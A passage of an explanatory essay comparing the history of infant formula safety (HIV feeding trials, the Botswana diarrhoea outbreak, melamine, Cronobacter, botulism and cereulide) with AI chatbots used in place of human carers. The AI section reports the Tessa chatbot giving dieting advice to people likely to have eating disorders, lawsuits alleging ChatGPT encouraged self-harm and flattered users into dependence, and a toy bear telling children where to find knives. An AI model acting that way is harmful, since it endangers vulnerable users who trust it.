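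The Mashi trial in Botswana, published as *Breastfeeding plus infant zidovudine prophylaxis for 6 months vs formula feeding* (2006), enrolled 1,200 women with HIV between 2001 and 2003. It assigned half of their infants to formula and half to six months of breastfeeding with zidovudine, a drug that reduces the risk of infection. At seven months, 5.6 percent of the formula group and 9.0 percent of the breastfeeding group had HIV, but 9.3 percent of the formula group had died, compared with 4.9 percent of the breastfeeding group. For every 1,000 infants, formula had prevented 34 infections but led to 44 more deaths. By 18 months the gap in mortality had narrowed, and the share of infants who had died or caught HIV was almost the same, at 13.9 percent with formula and 15.1 percent with breastfeeding.

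Giving antiretroviral drugs to mothers with HIV further strengthened the case for breastfeeding. *Effect of Formula Feeding and Breastfeeding on Child Growth, Infant Mortality* (Alvarez-Uria, Midde and colleagues, 2012) describes a programme in a district of India that gave the drugs to every pregnant woman with HIV.

| Place | HIV infections avoided with formula, per 1,000 infants | Extra deaths with formula, per 1,000 infants |
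|---|---|---|
| Nairobi, at two years | 162 | −44 (not significant) |
| Botswana, at seven months | 34 | 44 |
| India, deaths at one year | 31 | 89 |

The Indian figures come from an observational study. The programme gave formula to infants who were at high risk of catching HIV from breast milk and whose mothers may have been sicker, so formula probably did not cause some of the 89 deaths. The two trials do not have this problem.

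Counselling mothers did not always make formula safe. In the rural Rakai district of Uganda, *Survival of Infants Born to HIV-Positive Mothers, by Feeding Modality* followed 182 infants whose mothers chose how to feed them after counselling. By age one, 18 percent of the formula-fed infants had died, compared with 3 percent of the breastfed infants. Fewer than 4 percent of households had tap water, and many mothers prepared the formula badly despite the counselling. The breastfeeding figure is based on only about three deaths, so the ratio of the two death rates is very uncertain.

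In Abidjan, the largest city in Côte d'Ivoire, formula did much better. *Two-Year Morbidity–Mortality and Alternatives to Prolonged Breast-Feeding among Children* (Becquet, Bequet and colleagues, 2007) compared formula-fed infants with infants who breastfed for about four months. Both groups received nutritional advice and medical care for two years. The formula-fed infants had more diarrhoea and chest infections but were no more likely to die. A commentary on the study, *When Is Replacement Feeding Safe for Infants of HIV-Infected Women?*, points out that the mothers who chose formula were better educated and had better access to tap water. This weakens the comparison, but it suggests that many mothers judged correctly whether they could use formula safely.

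### The outbreak in Botswana

Botswana's government was meanwhile advising pregnant women with HIV not to breastfeed and giving them free formula. A third of the country's pregnant women had HIV in 2005. About 35 percent of all infants under six months were not breastfeeding, including some whose mothers did not have HIV.

Heavy rain in early 2006 contaminated water across the country. *Role of infant feeding and HIV in a severe diarrhoea outbreak* (Clayden, 2007) reports 35,046 cases of diarrhoea and 532 deaths among young children between January and March, compared with 9,166 cases and 21 deaths in the same months of 2005. Officials first suspected a virus. When they noticed that most of the sick children were bottle-fed, they asked the CDC for help, according to the Mail & Guardian.

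Investigators followed 153 children with diarrhoea at a hospital in Francistown. Nearly all were under two, and almost nine in ten of those were not breastfeeding. Thirty-three died, of whom at most one was breastfeeding. Only 18 percent of the children tested had HIV, so most of the sick children did not have the infection that the formula was meant to prevent. The infants who died while on the free formula programme had received, on average, 51 percent of the formula they were due. When it ran short, their mothers had no breast milk to fall back on.

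Two further studies support the link with feeding. *Case-control study to determine risk factors for diarrhea among children* (2010) compared 49 sick children with 61 healthy ones. The odds of breastfeeding were about 30 times lower among the sick children, but the confidence interval runs from 2 to 1,000, so the direction of the link is much more certain than its size. The sick children's parents were also more likely to store drinking water and less likely to wash their hands after using the toilet. *Population-based study of a widespread outbreak of diarrhea associated with increased mortality* (2009) surveyed 537 children around the country, found that breastfeeding protected against diarrhoea, and estimated 547 excess deaths.

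The outbreak alone does not prove that the policy was wrong, because formula also prevented HIV infections every year, which were less visible than children dying in hospital. The Mashi trial is better evidence because it counted both deaths and HIV infections. It enrolled its last mother in October 2003, but its full results did not appear until August 2006, five months after the outbreak. They showed that formula-fed and breastfed infants were about equally likely to survive without HIV, even with monthly examinations for their first seven months. A national programme that gave some infants only half their formula would probably do worse.

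Botswana kept its policy for several more years. *HIV-exposed children account for more than half of 24-month mortality in Botswana* records that in June 2012 the government changed its guidelines to let mothers on antiretroviral treatment choose to breastfeed.

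## What factory testing missed: melamine in 2008 and contamination since 2022

By 2008 formula manufacturers could measure the nutrients in every batch before selling it, and American law required them to. Bad formula can still pass if a supplier adds something that registers as the nutrient in the test, as milk dealers in China did, or if a contaminant is so rare that the samples miss it.

### Melamine and the protein test

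Most laboratories estimate the protein in a food by measuring its nitrogen and multiplying by 6.25, because protein is about 16 percent nitrogen. Melamine, a chemical used in plastics and resins, is about two-thirds nitrogen, so each gram of it adds roughly 4.2 grams to the protein estimate (0.667 × 6.25).

If a dealer adds half a litre of water to every litre of milk that is 3 percent protein, the dealer has 50 percent more to sell, but the protein falls to 2 percent, and a buyer who tests the milk will notice. Adding 0.24 grams of melamine per 100 grams of milk raises the protein reading by one percentage point (0.24 × 4.2), back to 3 percent. Dealers in China did this on a large scale, according to the International Risk Governance Council's *Emerging food safety risks* (2010).

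*The Melamine Incident* (Gossner, Schlundt and colleagues, 2009), written by World Health Organization staff, reports that Chinese authorities found melamine in the formula of 22 manufacturers, so changing brands would not always have protected a child. The Sanlu Group's formula was the worst affected. Of 40 samples of its powder taken from children's homes, 93 percent contained melamine, with a median of 1,900 milligrams per kilogram. That much melamine raises the measured protein by only 0.8 grams per 100 grams of powder. Drying the milk in the example above would have produced a far higher concentration, so the factories were probably mixing adulterated milk with unadulterated milk.

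Melamine does little harm in small amounts because the body excretes it quickly. At high doses it forms crystals in the urine, which can grow into stones and block the kidneys. Infants on the most contaminated brand typically swallowed 40 to 120 times the daily intake that WHO experts later judged tolerable. In late September 2008, WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* (2008) reported that nearly 40,000 children had sought treatment. By 1 December, the Chinese health ministry had counted 294,000 affected children, of whom 51,900 had been hospitalised and six had died. The count rose partly because doctors examined 22.4 million children, and many of those with stones had no symptoms.

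Sanlu learned of the problem long before the public did. Parents complained to the company about sick babies as early as December 2007, and the first known death was on 1 May 2008. Sanlu detected melamine in its products in June but did not tell the local government until August. The provincial government heard only on 9 September, the day a Shanghai newspaper reported that 14 infants in Gansu province had kidney stones.

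Manufacturers could have looked for melamine earlier. The same fraud had caused kidney failure in American pets in 2007, so people in the food industry had reason to know that the nitrogen test was easy to cheat. The contamination would also have been easy to detect, because the median level in the Sanlu samples was 1,900 times the limit of 1 milligram per kilogram that is now usual for infant food. A limit of zero would have been impractical, because traces of melamine get into food from packaging and pesticides. Canadian officials found melamine in 60 of 80 formulas, though never more than 0.35 milligrams per kilogram.

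A United Nations food safety meeting later set the first global melamine limits, according to Quality Assurance Magazine's *UN food safety meeting sets melamine limit*. Testing for melamine stops only this version of the fraud, since a dealer could switch to another cheap chemical that contains nitrogen. A test that separates the protein from the rest of the milk and measures the nitrogen in the protein alone is harder to cheat. Chemists knew how to do that well before 2008, but the ordinary test was cheaper and worked well on milk from honest suppliers.

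### Why thirty samples are not enough

Bacteria are harder to find than melamine because they do not spread evenly through a batch. The most feared in powdered formula is *Cronobacter*, which rarely infects infants but can cause fatal blood infections or meningitis. *The anatomy of a sampling plan* (Zwietering, 2020) describes the test recommended by Codex, the international body for food standards. The laboratory takes 30 samples of 10 grams each, and the batch fails if any sample contains *Cronobacter*.

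The samples add up to 300 grams. If a batch contains one bacterium per kilogram, evenly spread, the samples will contain 0.3 bacteria on average. The chance that they contain none, and the batch passes, is e^−0.3, or about 74 percent. A ten-tonne batch that passed would go on sale with about 10,000 bacteria in it. Few of them would make an infant ill, but *Cronobacter* can multiply in a bottle left warm.

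Real contamination is often clumped, which makes it harder to find. If the same bacteria stick together in groups of ten, there is only one group in every 10 kilograms, and the samples are much more likely to miss them all. Food Ingredients First's *Infant formula checks can be optimized with stratified sampling patterns, study flags* describes a simulation that compared four sampling plans. The table gives the chance of passing under each plan, calculated from the formula above and assuming that the laboratory detects every bacterium in its samples. The first three plans are consistent with international guidance, and the last is a stricter plan from industry.

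| Samples | Powder tested | Chance of passing, single bacteria | Chance of passing, clumps of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 of 10 g | 0.3 kg | 74% | 97% |
| 30 of 25 g | 0.75 kg | 47% | 93% |
| 60 of 25 g | 1.5 kg | 22% | 86% |
| 180 of 25 g | 4.5 kg | 1% | 64% |

The researchers based their simulation on two contaminated European batches from the 2010s. In the batch that the manufacturer recalled, 42 percent of samples contained *Cronobacter*, and testing thirty samples would almost never miss that. The other batch stayed on the market. Only 1 percent of its samples contained the bacterium, so thirty samples would miss it 74 percent of the time (0.99³⁰), the same rate as in the example of one bacterium per kilogram.

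Spreading the samples evenly over the production run helps catch a long stretch of bad powder, but helps little with a short one. If the bad stretch is 1 percent of the run, evenly spread samples find it at most 30 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for random samples.

Results from several batches are much more informative. If a factory keeps producing powder with one bacterium per kilogram, the chance that ten batches in a row all pass is 5 percent. A failed batch therefore suggests that the batches that passed may also be contaminated, and a manufacturer who destroys only the failed batch and ships the others ignores most of what the test revealed.

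Careful bottle preparation also protects infants. Food Standards Australia New Zealand's *Supporting Document 4* (2026) estimates the risk from *Cronobacter* by combining a 30-sample test with different ways of preparing the bottle. Very hot water kills the bacteria, so using it can make up for some of what the samples miss.

### The Abbott plant, 2022

In February 2022 Abbott Nutrition recalled powdered formula made at its plant in Sturgis, Michigan, and stopped production there. CDC's *Cronobacter Outbreak Linked to Powdered Infant Formula* (2022) reports four infected infants in Minnesota, Ohio and Texas who had drunk formula from the plant. Two of them died, and the infection may have contributed to both deaths.

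Before selling its products, Abbott tested only what the FDA (2022) called a limited number of samples. Inspectors who arrived at the end of January found *Cronobacter* in five samples from the factory environment, each with a different strain, although all the formula that the FDA tested was negative. Abbott had itself found the bacteria in finished powder, according to the inspection report quoted in Citeline's *Before Infant Formula Recall, Abbott ‘Closed-Done’ With Investigation Complaint Referencing Death*. The inspectors also criticised how the company investigated complaints.

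Nobody has shown that the plant's formula infected the four infants. Bacteria were available from only two of them, and these matched neither each other nor any strain found at the plant. Abbott's *An Update on Our Sturgis Facility and a Misleading ProPublica Story* says that every unopened container from the same lots tested negative. This evidence favours Abbott but does not rule out the plant as the source. Inspectors who find five strains in five samples have probably not found them all, and a negative test on a few tins means little when bacteria are rare. On the other hand, Abbott sold so much formula that some infants with *Cronobacter* would have been drinking it even if it had not infected them.

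Better records of the disease might have settled the question. In 2022 only one state required doctors to report *Cronobacter* infections, so the FDA relied mainly on complaints from parents and doctors. Laboratories rarely sequenced the bacteria's DNA, which made it hard for investigators to connect cases. The first of the four infants fell ill on 6 September 2021, and the recall began more than five months later.

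Closing the plant worsened a national shortage of formula, according to FX Empire's *What happened with Abbott baby formula that worsened a U.S. shortage*. The FDA warned parents not to add extra water to formula or make it at home, both of which had killed infants in the past. It let Abbott release special formulas for children with rare metabolic disorders, even though they came from the same plant, because going without could be more dangerous to them than the bacteria. In May it relaxed enforcement of some rules to let in more foreign formula. Abbott agreed to a court order requiring it to correct the problems, and the plant restarted on 4 June, according to Eagle San Antonio's *FDA closes investigation into contaminated powdered infant formula produced by Abbott Nutrition*.

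The inspectors had good reason to distrust the plant's powder, but the closure did so much harm only because the country depended on a few large factories. If there had been ten plants of similar size with spare capacity, the FDA could have shut one without leaving parents to search for formula.

### Botulism from ByHeart formula, 2025

The bacterium *Clostridium botulinum* forms spores that survive pasteurisation. Older children and adults can usually swallow them safely, but in an infant's gut the spores can grow and produce a toxin that paralyses muscles. The baby becomes constipated, feeds poorly and cannot hold up its head, and in severe cases it stops breathing.

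In 2025 ByHeart, a small American brand, caused the first documented outbreak of botulism from infant formula in the United States. The FDA's *Outbreak Investigation of Infant Botulism* (2025) lists 48 infants in 17 states, 28 with confirmed and 20 with probable botulism. All 48 went into hospital and none died.

California's public health department noticed the outbreak because it runs a programme that advises doctors across the country on infant botulism. From 1 August to 10 November, 84 American infants received treatment for the disease, and 36 of them had drunk some powdered formula. ByHeart had about 1 percent of the market, so fewer than one of the 36 would be expected to have drunk its formula by chance, but 15 had. This is the same kind of evidence that exposed Neo-Mull-Soy in 1979, and it is much stronger than anything investigators had against Abbott. ByHeart recalled two lots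 on 8 November, three months after the first known illness, and everything else three days later.

No rule required manufacturers to test for *C. botulinum*. Food Quality and Safety's *Botulism Testing* quotes an expert who knew of no food that anyone routinely tested for its spores, because the tests took so long and would nearly always be negative. Some dairies instead used a cheaper test that counts a wider group of bacteria. In *Detection and characterization of Clostridium botulinum isolated from powdered infant formula*, Nadala, Themeli and colleagues found *C. botulinum* in ByHeart samples in which the cheaper test detected nothing, and concluded that screening with that test would not have prevented the outbreak. The researchers worked for ByHeart and a laboratory it used, so they had an interest in showing that this precaution would have failed.

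Testing directly for *C. botulinum* might well have caught the contamination. After the recall, ByHeart tested 36 samples from unopened packages and found the bacterium in six, all from two batches. If one sample in six from a batch is positive, testing thirty will miss the contamination less than 1 percent of the time, so testing on that scale would probably have kept those two batches out of the shops. But investigators chose them because infants had already fallen ill, and other batches may have held far fewer spores. Gounder, in *Why baby formula keeps causing botulism outbreaks*, reports that, according to one public health laboratory, finding the spores can require testing hundreds of grams of powder. Results can take two weeks or more, and few laboratories are allowed to handle the organism because its toxin could be used as a weapon.

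The Reagan-Udall Foundation's *Applying the Science of Infant Formula Safety* (2026) reports on a July 2026 meeting of manufacturers, researchers and officials. They agreed that even the best current tests cannot guarantee safe powder and that the industry has no standard method for detecting *C. botulinum*. ByHeart and a dairy trade association paid for the meeting, and the conclusion about the limits of testing suits companies that would prefer not to hold every batch for weeks, but the sampling arithmetic supports it. The participants also did not know how many spores it takes to make an infant ill, so they could not say how sensitive a test needs to be.

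The spores probably came from an ingredient. Genetic sequencing matched bacteria from one sick infant to ByHeart's formula and to a batch of organic whole milk powder. Organic West Milk had supplied the milk and Dairy Farmers of America had dried it. The FDA announced the first of these matches in January 2026. A second brand, Nara Organics, was still on sale after ByHeart's recall. It recalled its formula in June after infants on it developed botulism, and investigators eventually confirmed four cases. FDA's *Post-Outbreak Response Activities* says that Nara's formula contained milk from the same two suppliers, and that bacteria from one of the infants matched those from the ByHeart outbreak.

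The FDA has not found where the milk became contaminated. Early in 2026 it began testing dairy ingredients to see whether this was "a foreseeable hazard that companies could test for", as an official put it in Claims Journal (2026). It took 12 samples of powdered milk from each of four suppliers. Two samples from one supplier contained a related bacterium with a gene for botulinum toxin, though nobody had used that powder in infant formula. Twelve samples are too few to rule out contamination at the other three suppliers, because if 5 percent of a supplier's powder were contaminated, all twelve would be clean more than half the time.

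### Cereulide in an added fat, 2024–2026

Some manufacturers add arachidonic acid, a fatty acid found in human milk, to their formulas. From October 2024, deliveries of arachidonic acid oil from one Chinese producer contained cereulide, a toxin that causes sudden vomiting. Heating the oil enough to kill *Bacillus cereus*, the bacterium that makes the toxin, leaves the toxin intact. A factory could therefore find no living bacteria in a product that still made infants sick.

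ECDC and EFSA's *Multi-country foodborne event caused by cereulide in infant formula products* (2026), a report by the European Union's disease and food safety agencies, says that a Swiss company detected cereulide at its Dutch plant in late November 2025 and began recalling formula on 10 December. *EFSA Reviews Cereulide Infant Formula Incident, Says Likelihood of Exposure is Low* (Forcinio, 2026) identifies the company as Nestlé. A Swiss supplier that had blended the oil before passing it on checked its deliveries since April 2023 and found that the contamination had begun about 14 months before the recall and peaked in July 2025.

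Those findings led other companies to check their products, and by February 2026 eight had issued recalls. WHO's *International food safety event* (2026) reports that affected products had gone to 99 countries and territories. It counts 144 suspected and confirmed cases in ten countries. Laboratories had confirmed only eight of these, all in Belgium. Another 253 reports came from parents in Denmark and the Netherlands. France investigated the deaths of two infants who had drunk recalled formula but had found no link by mid-February.

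The true number of cases could be much higher or lower. Most laboratories cannot test patients for cereulide, and a vomiting baby in winter usually has a virus. Parents who heard about the recall may have blamed the formula for an ordinary infection, but few would have suspected the formula in the summer of 2025, when the oil was most contaminated. Doctors have one way to tell the two causes apart, because a virus tends to spread through a household and cereulide does not.

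Manufacturers did not routinely test for cereulide and had no official limit to test against. The European Food Safety Authority published one on 2 February 2026, almost two months after the first recall. FoodNavigator's *New safety thresholds for toxin disrupting infant formula sector* (2026) gives it as 0.014 micrograms per kilogram of body weight, or 0.07 micrograms for an infant weighing 5 kilograms. Companies then recalled more products that were unlikely to meet it. Later that month the European Commission tightened import controls on arachidonic acid oil from China. By mid-February the Chinese authorities had not explained how the toxin got into the oil or who else had bought the oil.

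### Tracing and recall

In three of these four cases, the authorities learned of the problem because infants fell ill. The table shows the time from the first known sign to a public warning or recall. For cereulide, the starting point is the first contaminated oil, because nobody knows when the first infant fell ill.

| Case | First known sign | Public warning or recall | Delay | What prompted it |
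|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melamine | Complaints, December 2007 | September 2008 | About 9 months | Infants with kidney stones |
| Abbott | Illness, September 2021 | February 2022 | 5 months | Complaints to the FDA |
| ByHeart | Illness, August 2025 | November 2025 | 3 months | Unusual pattern of botulism cases |
| Cereulide | Contaminated oil, October 2024 | December 2025 | 14 months | A test at a factory |

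Testing formula is most reliable when the maker knows what to look for, has a limit to compare the result with, and can expect the substance to be evenly mixed. All of this is true of chloride, and has been true of melamine since 2008. Regulators are now trying to extend such tests to the newer dangers. In June 2026 international experts recommended updating the Codex code on powdered formula, according to Food Safety Magazine. *EU Proposes Maximum Limits for Cereulide in Infant Formula* (Food Safety Magazine, 2026) reports that the European Commission proposed legal limits for cereulide in September. But a limit protects infants only from a danger already discovered, and no practical number of samples will find every rare clump of bacteria.

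Testing therefore can't catch every problem with formula, and much of its safety depends on noticing illness quickly, tracing it to a product and removing that product from sale. This works best when the disease is rare and distinctive and the records are good. Fifteen cases of botulism were enough to identify ByHeart formula as the source, but hundreds of cases of vomiting might have gone unnoticed. Investigators can then use stored samples and genetic sequencing to trace the contamination to an ingredient, provided every company in the supply chain cooperates.

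Recalls are also slow to reach every tin. A month after the ByHeart recall, the FDA sent warning letters to four large retailers that had left the formula on their shelves. Online sellers had shipped some of it to other countries, including Argentina and Thailand. Tins already in family kitchens are even harder to recover.

When a formula is recalled, parents also need something else to feed the baby. The recall of every ByHeart product caused no shortage because the brand had only about 1 percent of the American market. A fault in a larger manufacturer's formula can reach more infants, and the formula is harder to withdraw because more of them need a replacement.

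## AI systems used in place of human carers

For more than 20 years the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, ran a helpline. According to Morris (2023), six employees and about 200 volunteers dealt with nearly 70,000 people in 2022, and a surge of calls during the pandemic had left the staff burnt out. In 2023, after the employees decided to form a union, NEDA announced that it would close the helpline and promoted a chatbot called Tessa in its place. Tessa was due to take over on 1 June, but NEDA withdrew it on 30 May for giving dieting advice. People who had relied on the helpline could no longer turn to the volunteers or the chatbot, though the charity still offered a screening tool and a map of resources.

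### Tessa before and after its upgrade

Tessa had better evidence behind it than most chatbots. In a trial reported in *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021), psychologists randomly assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder to the chatbot or to a waiting list, and followed them for six months. Worries about weight and shape fell by about 0.2 standard deviations more in the chatbot group. This is a small effect, in which the average woman with the chatbot improved more than roughly 58 percent of those without it. The odds of staying free of an eating disorder were about twice as high with the chatbot. Depression and anxiety changed no more in the chatbot group than in the waiting-list group.

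The trial tested prevention in women who did not yet have an eating disorder, whereas many people who contact a helpline do. It compared the chatbot with waiting, not with talking to a trained volunteer. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the team that built Tessa, told the medical news site MDedge that an earlier online version of the programme had worked better with a human moderator. The chatbot was a cheaper way to do some of the moderator's work. In an interview quoted by Gizmodo, she also said that Tessa was not an open-ended "listening ear" like the helpline. Tessa offered nothing when a Gizmodo reporter typed "I hate my body".

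The version in the trial could only choose from replies that its designers had written. Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2022) reported in *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* that such chatbots respond poorly when users type something their designers did not anticipate. But a fixed script limits how badly a chatbot can go wrong. In 2022 Cass, the company that operated Tessa for NEDA free of charge, removed that limit by adding a generative AI feature that composed new answers. The trial's results did not apply to this version, just as ten years of safe sales did not show that Neo-Mull-Soy was safe once Syntex stopped adding salt.

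Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) describes how Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had had an eating disorder, exposed the fault. She asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders, and it soon recommended a weekly weight-loss target and a daily calorie limit. According to CBS News' *Eating disorder helpline shuts down AI chatbot that gave bad advice*, it also suggested that she buy calipers to measure her body fat. Many diet programmes give the same advice to the general public, but it was dangerous here because the people reading it were likely to have eating disorders.

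NEDA and Cass disagree about whether NEDA knew of the new feature. Michiel Rauws, the head of Cass, said the upgrade was part of NEDA's contract. Liz Thompson, NEDA's chief executive, said Cass never told the charity about it and NEDA would not have approved. Rauws also said NEDA had complained earlier in 2023 about an answer from the generative feature, but Thompson did not know which incident he meant. Both could be telling the truth, since someone at NEDA could have reported a bad answer without knowing how the software had produced it.

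An earlier complaint is better documented. In October 2022 Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating disorder charity, sent NEDA screenshots of messages from Tessa advising her to avoid "unhealthy" snacks. The wording was quickly removed. Rauws said it came from the chatbot's prewritten script, but Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written it. Whoever is right, NEDA had known for about seven months that Tessa could produce advice its designers did not recognise, and it still chose Tessa to replace the helpline.

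Checking the chatbot would have taken little effort. Maxwell found the fault in one conversation, with an obvious first question, and a few helpline volunteers could have held a hundred such conversations in a week. Maxwell and Ostroff were both professionals trying out the chatbot, so their screenshots show what Tessa could produce, but not how many ill people read something similar or got worse because of it.

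### Chatbots as companions and advisers

Most people who confide in a chatbot already used it for homework or office work and then began to ask it about other things, rather than turning to it because an institution closed a service. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of these, 82 percent had used AI to look something up, 68 percent had asked it for advice and 33 percent had used it as a companion. Almost half of the Australians who had an AI companion rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12 percent in Poland.

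Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) describes another survey, in 11 countries, that reached a similar figure. It reports that most young people with a companion would open up to it more readily than to certain people close to them. But estimates depend heavily on the question asked. Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025) cites a report in which only 15 percent of teenagers used chatbots for companionship and 18 percent for advice on personal issues.

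Gallup's figures also imply that at least about four in five of the young people who used AI as a companion had a strong friendship in person. About 93 percent of all respondents had one, so even if the other 7 percent all used AI as a companion, they would account for only 7 percentage points of the 33 percent who did. Companion users with such friendships are in a much better position than a newborn fed only formula. But young people with no close friends of any kind were especially likely to lack a trusted adult outside the family, so they may gain the most from a chatbot and have the fewest people to notice if it harms them.

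The young people who used AI as a friend were lonelier than those who did not. Gallup's researchers warned that they could not tell whether loneliness leads people to chatbots or chatbots make people lonelier. Woodbury had the same difficulty with bottle-feeding and frailty in infants.

### The lawsuits over deaths

Several families have sued AI companies after a relative died by suicide. Their complaints contain detailed allegations, but no court has so far found that a chatbot caused one of these deaths.

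The first prominent case concerned Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in October 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case in January 2026 after the parties agreed to settle. Related settlements covered suits in Colorado, New York and Texas, according to AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026). The settlements avoided trials, so the question of cause remains open. In October 2026 Character.AI filed for bankruptcy and put itself up for sale, according to Dupré's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026).

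OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, faces many more claims. The parents of Adam Raine, who died in April 2025 at the age of 16, allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to harm himself and instructed him in how to do it. He had begun using it as a study aid seven months earlier, according to the law firm Tyson & Mendes. In February 2026 a San Francisco court grouped this case with eleven others. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five wrongful-death claims among them, over people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48, so the alleged danger extends to adults.

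By December the group had grown to 33 cases, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One of the newest cases involves Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who had used ChatGPT for schoolwork since 2023. His family alleges that when he expressed suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. His father said the family had not been worried, because they felt their son was "totally safe".

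| Case | Main allegation | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia against Character.AI and Google | Conversations with chatbot characters led to a boy's suicide | Settled, with no finding on the cause |
| 33 private suits against OpenAI | ChatGPT contributed to deaths, self-harm and delusions | In progress before one judge in San Francisco |
| Eight US states against OpenAI | OpenAI misled the public about ChatGPT's safety, especially for children | Filed on 14 October 2026 |

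Much of the private litigation depends on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. The maker of a defective product can be liable even if it was not careless. OpenAI argues that it provides a service, to which that stricter standard does not apply. The states rely on consumer protection law instead. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that their main charge is that the company made unfounded claims of safety, which depends more on what OpenAI told its customers than on the cause of any one death. The states also object to some models flattering users and imitating human emotion, which they regard as a deliberate way to build dependence. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading" protections for young users, including parental controls and break reminders (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

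Journalists and commentators often repeat these allegations as facts. Brookings, for example, states that a Character.AI chatbot "convinced the boy to kill himself", a claim his mother's lawyers would have had to prove.

Proving that chatbots raise the risk of suicide is hard because so many people use them. About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 9,000 of every 100 million users would die by suicide in a year even if chatbots had no effect, and some of them would have discussed suicide with a chatbot beforehand. So a list of deaths among users cannot show that chatbots raise the risk, just as a few *Cronobacter* infections among infants on a popular formula could not show that the formula caused them.

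The saved conversations are stronger evidence because they show what the chatbot wrote to a person in danger. A reply that encourages self-harm is a serious fault whether or not it changed the outcome. But the conversations don't establish whether the person would have lived without the chatbot, or how many others it talked out of suicide. Finding out would require comparing similar people with and without access, and the study would have to be very large because suicide is rare.

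### Toys that talk to small children

Manufacturers have also put chatbots into soft toys and small robots for children, including some who are too young to read. For *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund tested several in long conversations. A teddy bear called Kumma told the testers where to find knives and matches and discussed sexual subjects. Its maker, FoloToy, stopped selling the bear but soon resumed sales after what it called a safety review.

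An adult can find faults of this kind by talking to the toy for an hour, but the effect on a child's development is harder to determine. Small children learn to talk and take turns mainly with people, who misunderstand them, get bored and want things of their own. A toy that answers every remark immediately might give a child useful practice, or it might replace some of the conversation that teaches these skills. Toys based on generative AI have been on sale for only a few years, so no one has yet been able to follow a two-year-old with such a toy into adolescence.

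Researchers could still learn something sooner by giving talking toys to half of a group of families and ordinary toys to the rest, then recording after three months how much parents and children talk to each other. This would be no harder than the growth study that American rules require for a new formula. Most of these children would otherwise have an ordinary teddy bear, so families would lose little by waiting for the results.

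### What the trials have measured

The first randomised trial of a generative AI chatbot designed for therapy had encouraging results. Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder, to a chatbot called Therabot or a waiting list. After four weeks, depression scores among those with depression fell by 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 points in the waiting-list group. Anxiety symptoms and worries about eating also improved more with Therabot.

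Testimonials can overstate how much a chatbot helped. The waiting-list group improved more than 40 percent as much as the Therabot group, presumably because people tend to volunteer for a study when they feel at their worst. A user who recovered would naturally credit the chatbot with all of the improvement, as parents credited patent foods when their babies gained weight.

Staff read the conversations during the trial and stepped in when a participant seemed to be in danger or Therabot gave unsuitable advice. The trial therefore tested the chatbot with human supervisors, not the same software as a company might sell it to a million people without them.

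Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied ordinary use in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a four-week experiment with 981 people. They randomly assigned participants to a chatbot that used text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations, and asked them to use it for at least five minutes a day. People who used it more ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how much to use it, so, as with Gallup's result, heavier use may not have caused these differences. Every group had a chatbot, so the experiment could not show what would happen without one.

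In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. The fourteen-day group became less lonely than the one-day group, spent more time socialising and met more people in person. The difference in loneliness was small and only just statistically significant (p = 0.03), but it remained two weeks after participants resumed using AI.

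The participants mostly used AI for practical tasks rather than company, with 84 percent naming productivity as their most common use. They explained in their own words that without AI they had asked other people for help with tasks, which evidently sometimes led to more conversation. If that explanation is right, studies that measure only companion chatbots miss part of the effect, because an assistant that never discusses feelings can still remove a reason to call a friend.

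Participants knew which group they were in, which may have affected the results, since people who give something up for two weeks may expect to feel better or make an effort to see friends. The trial also provides little evidence about isolated people, who may have nobody to ask. Even so, it is encouraging that these adults could turn back to other people within days, which is much easier than restarting a mother's milk supply.

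In teaching, three randomised trials from 2026 had very different results, and none of them simply replaced a teacher with AI. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (Google DeepMind, 2026) found that eight weeks of teacher-led lessons with Google's Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a typical year's progress there. The strongest pupils gained most. Google was testing its own product, but the gain is large enough to take seriously.

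Oreopoulos and Low (2026) tested Khan Academy's online lessons with an added AI tutor in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. *One Click Away* reports that pupils seldom used the AI tutor and that gains were small, similar to those from the lessons alone. An optional AI tutor can fail because the children who need it don't open it, which a human tutor sitting beside them would notice.

*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu et al., 2026) compared sections of the same courses taught by 30 instructors at a US university and found that access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. A fall of that size would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. One possible reason is that students let the tutor do work they would have learned from. A school that adopted the tutor because of the result from Sierra Leone could have made its students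 worse off.

### When people stop practising

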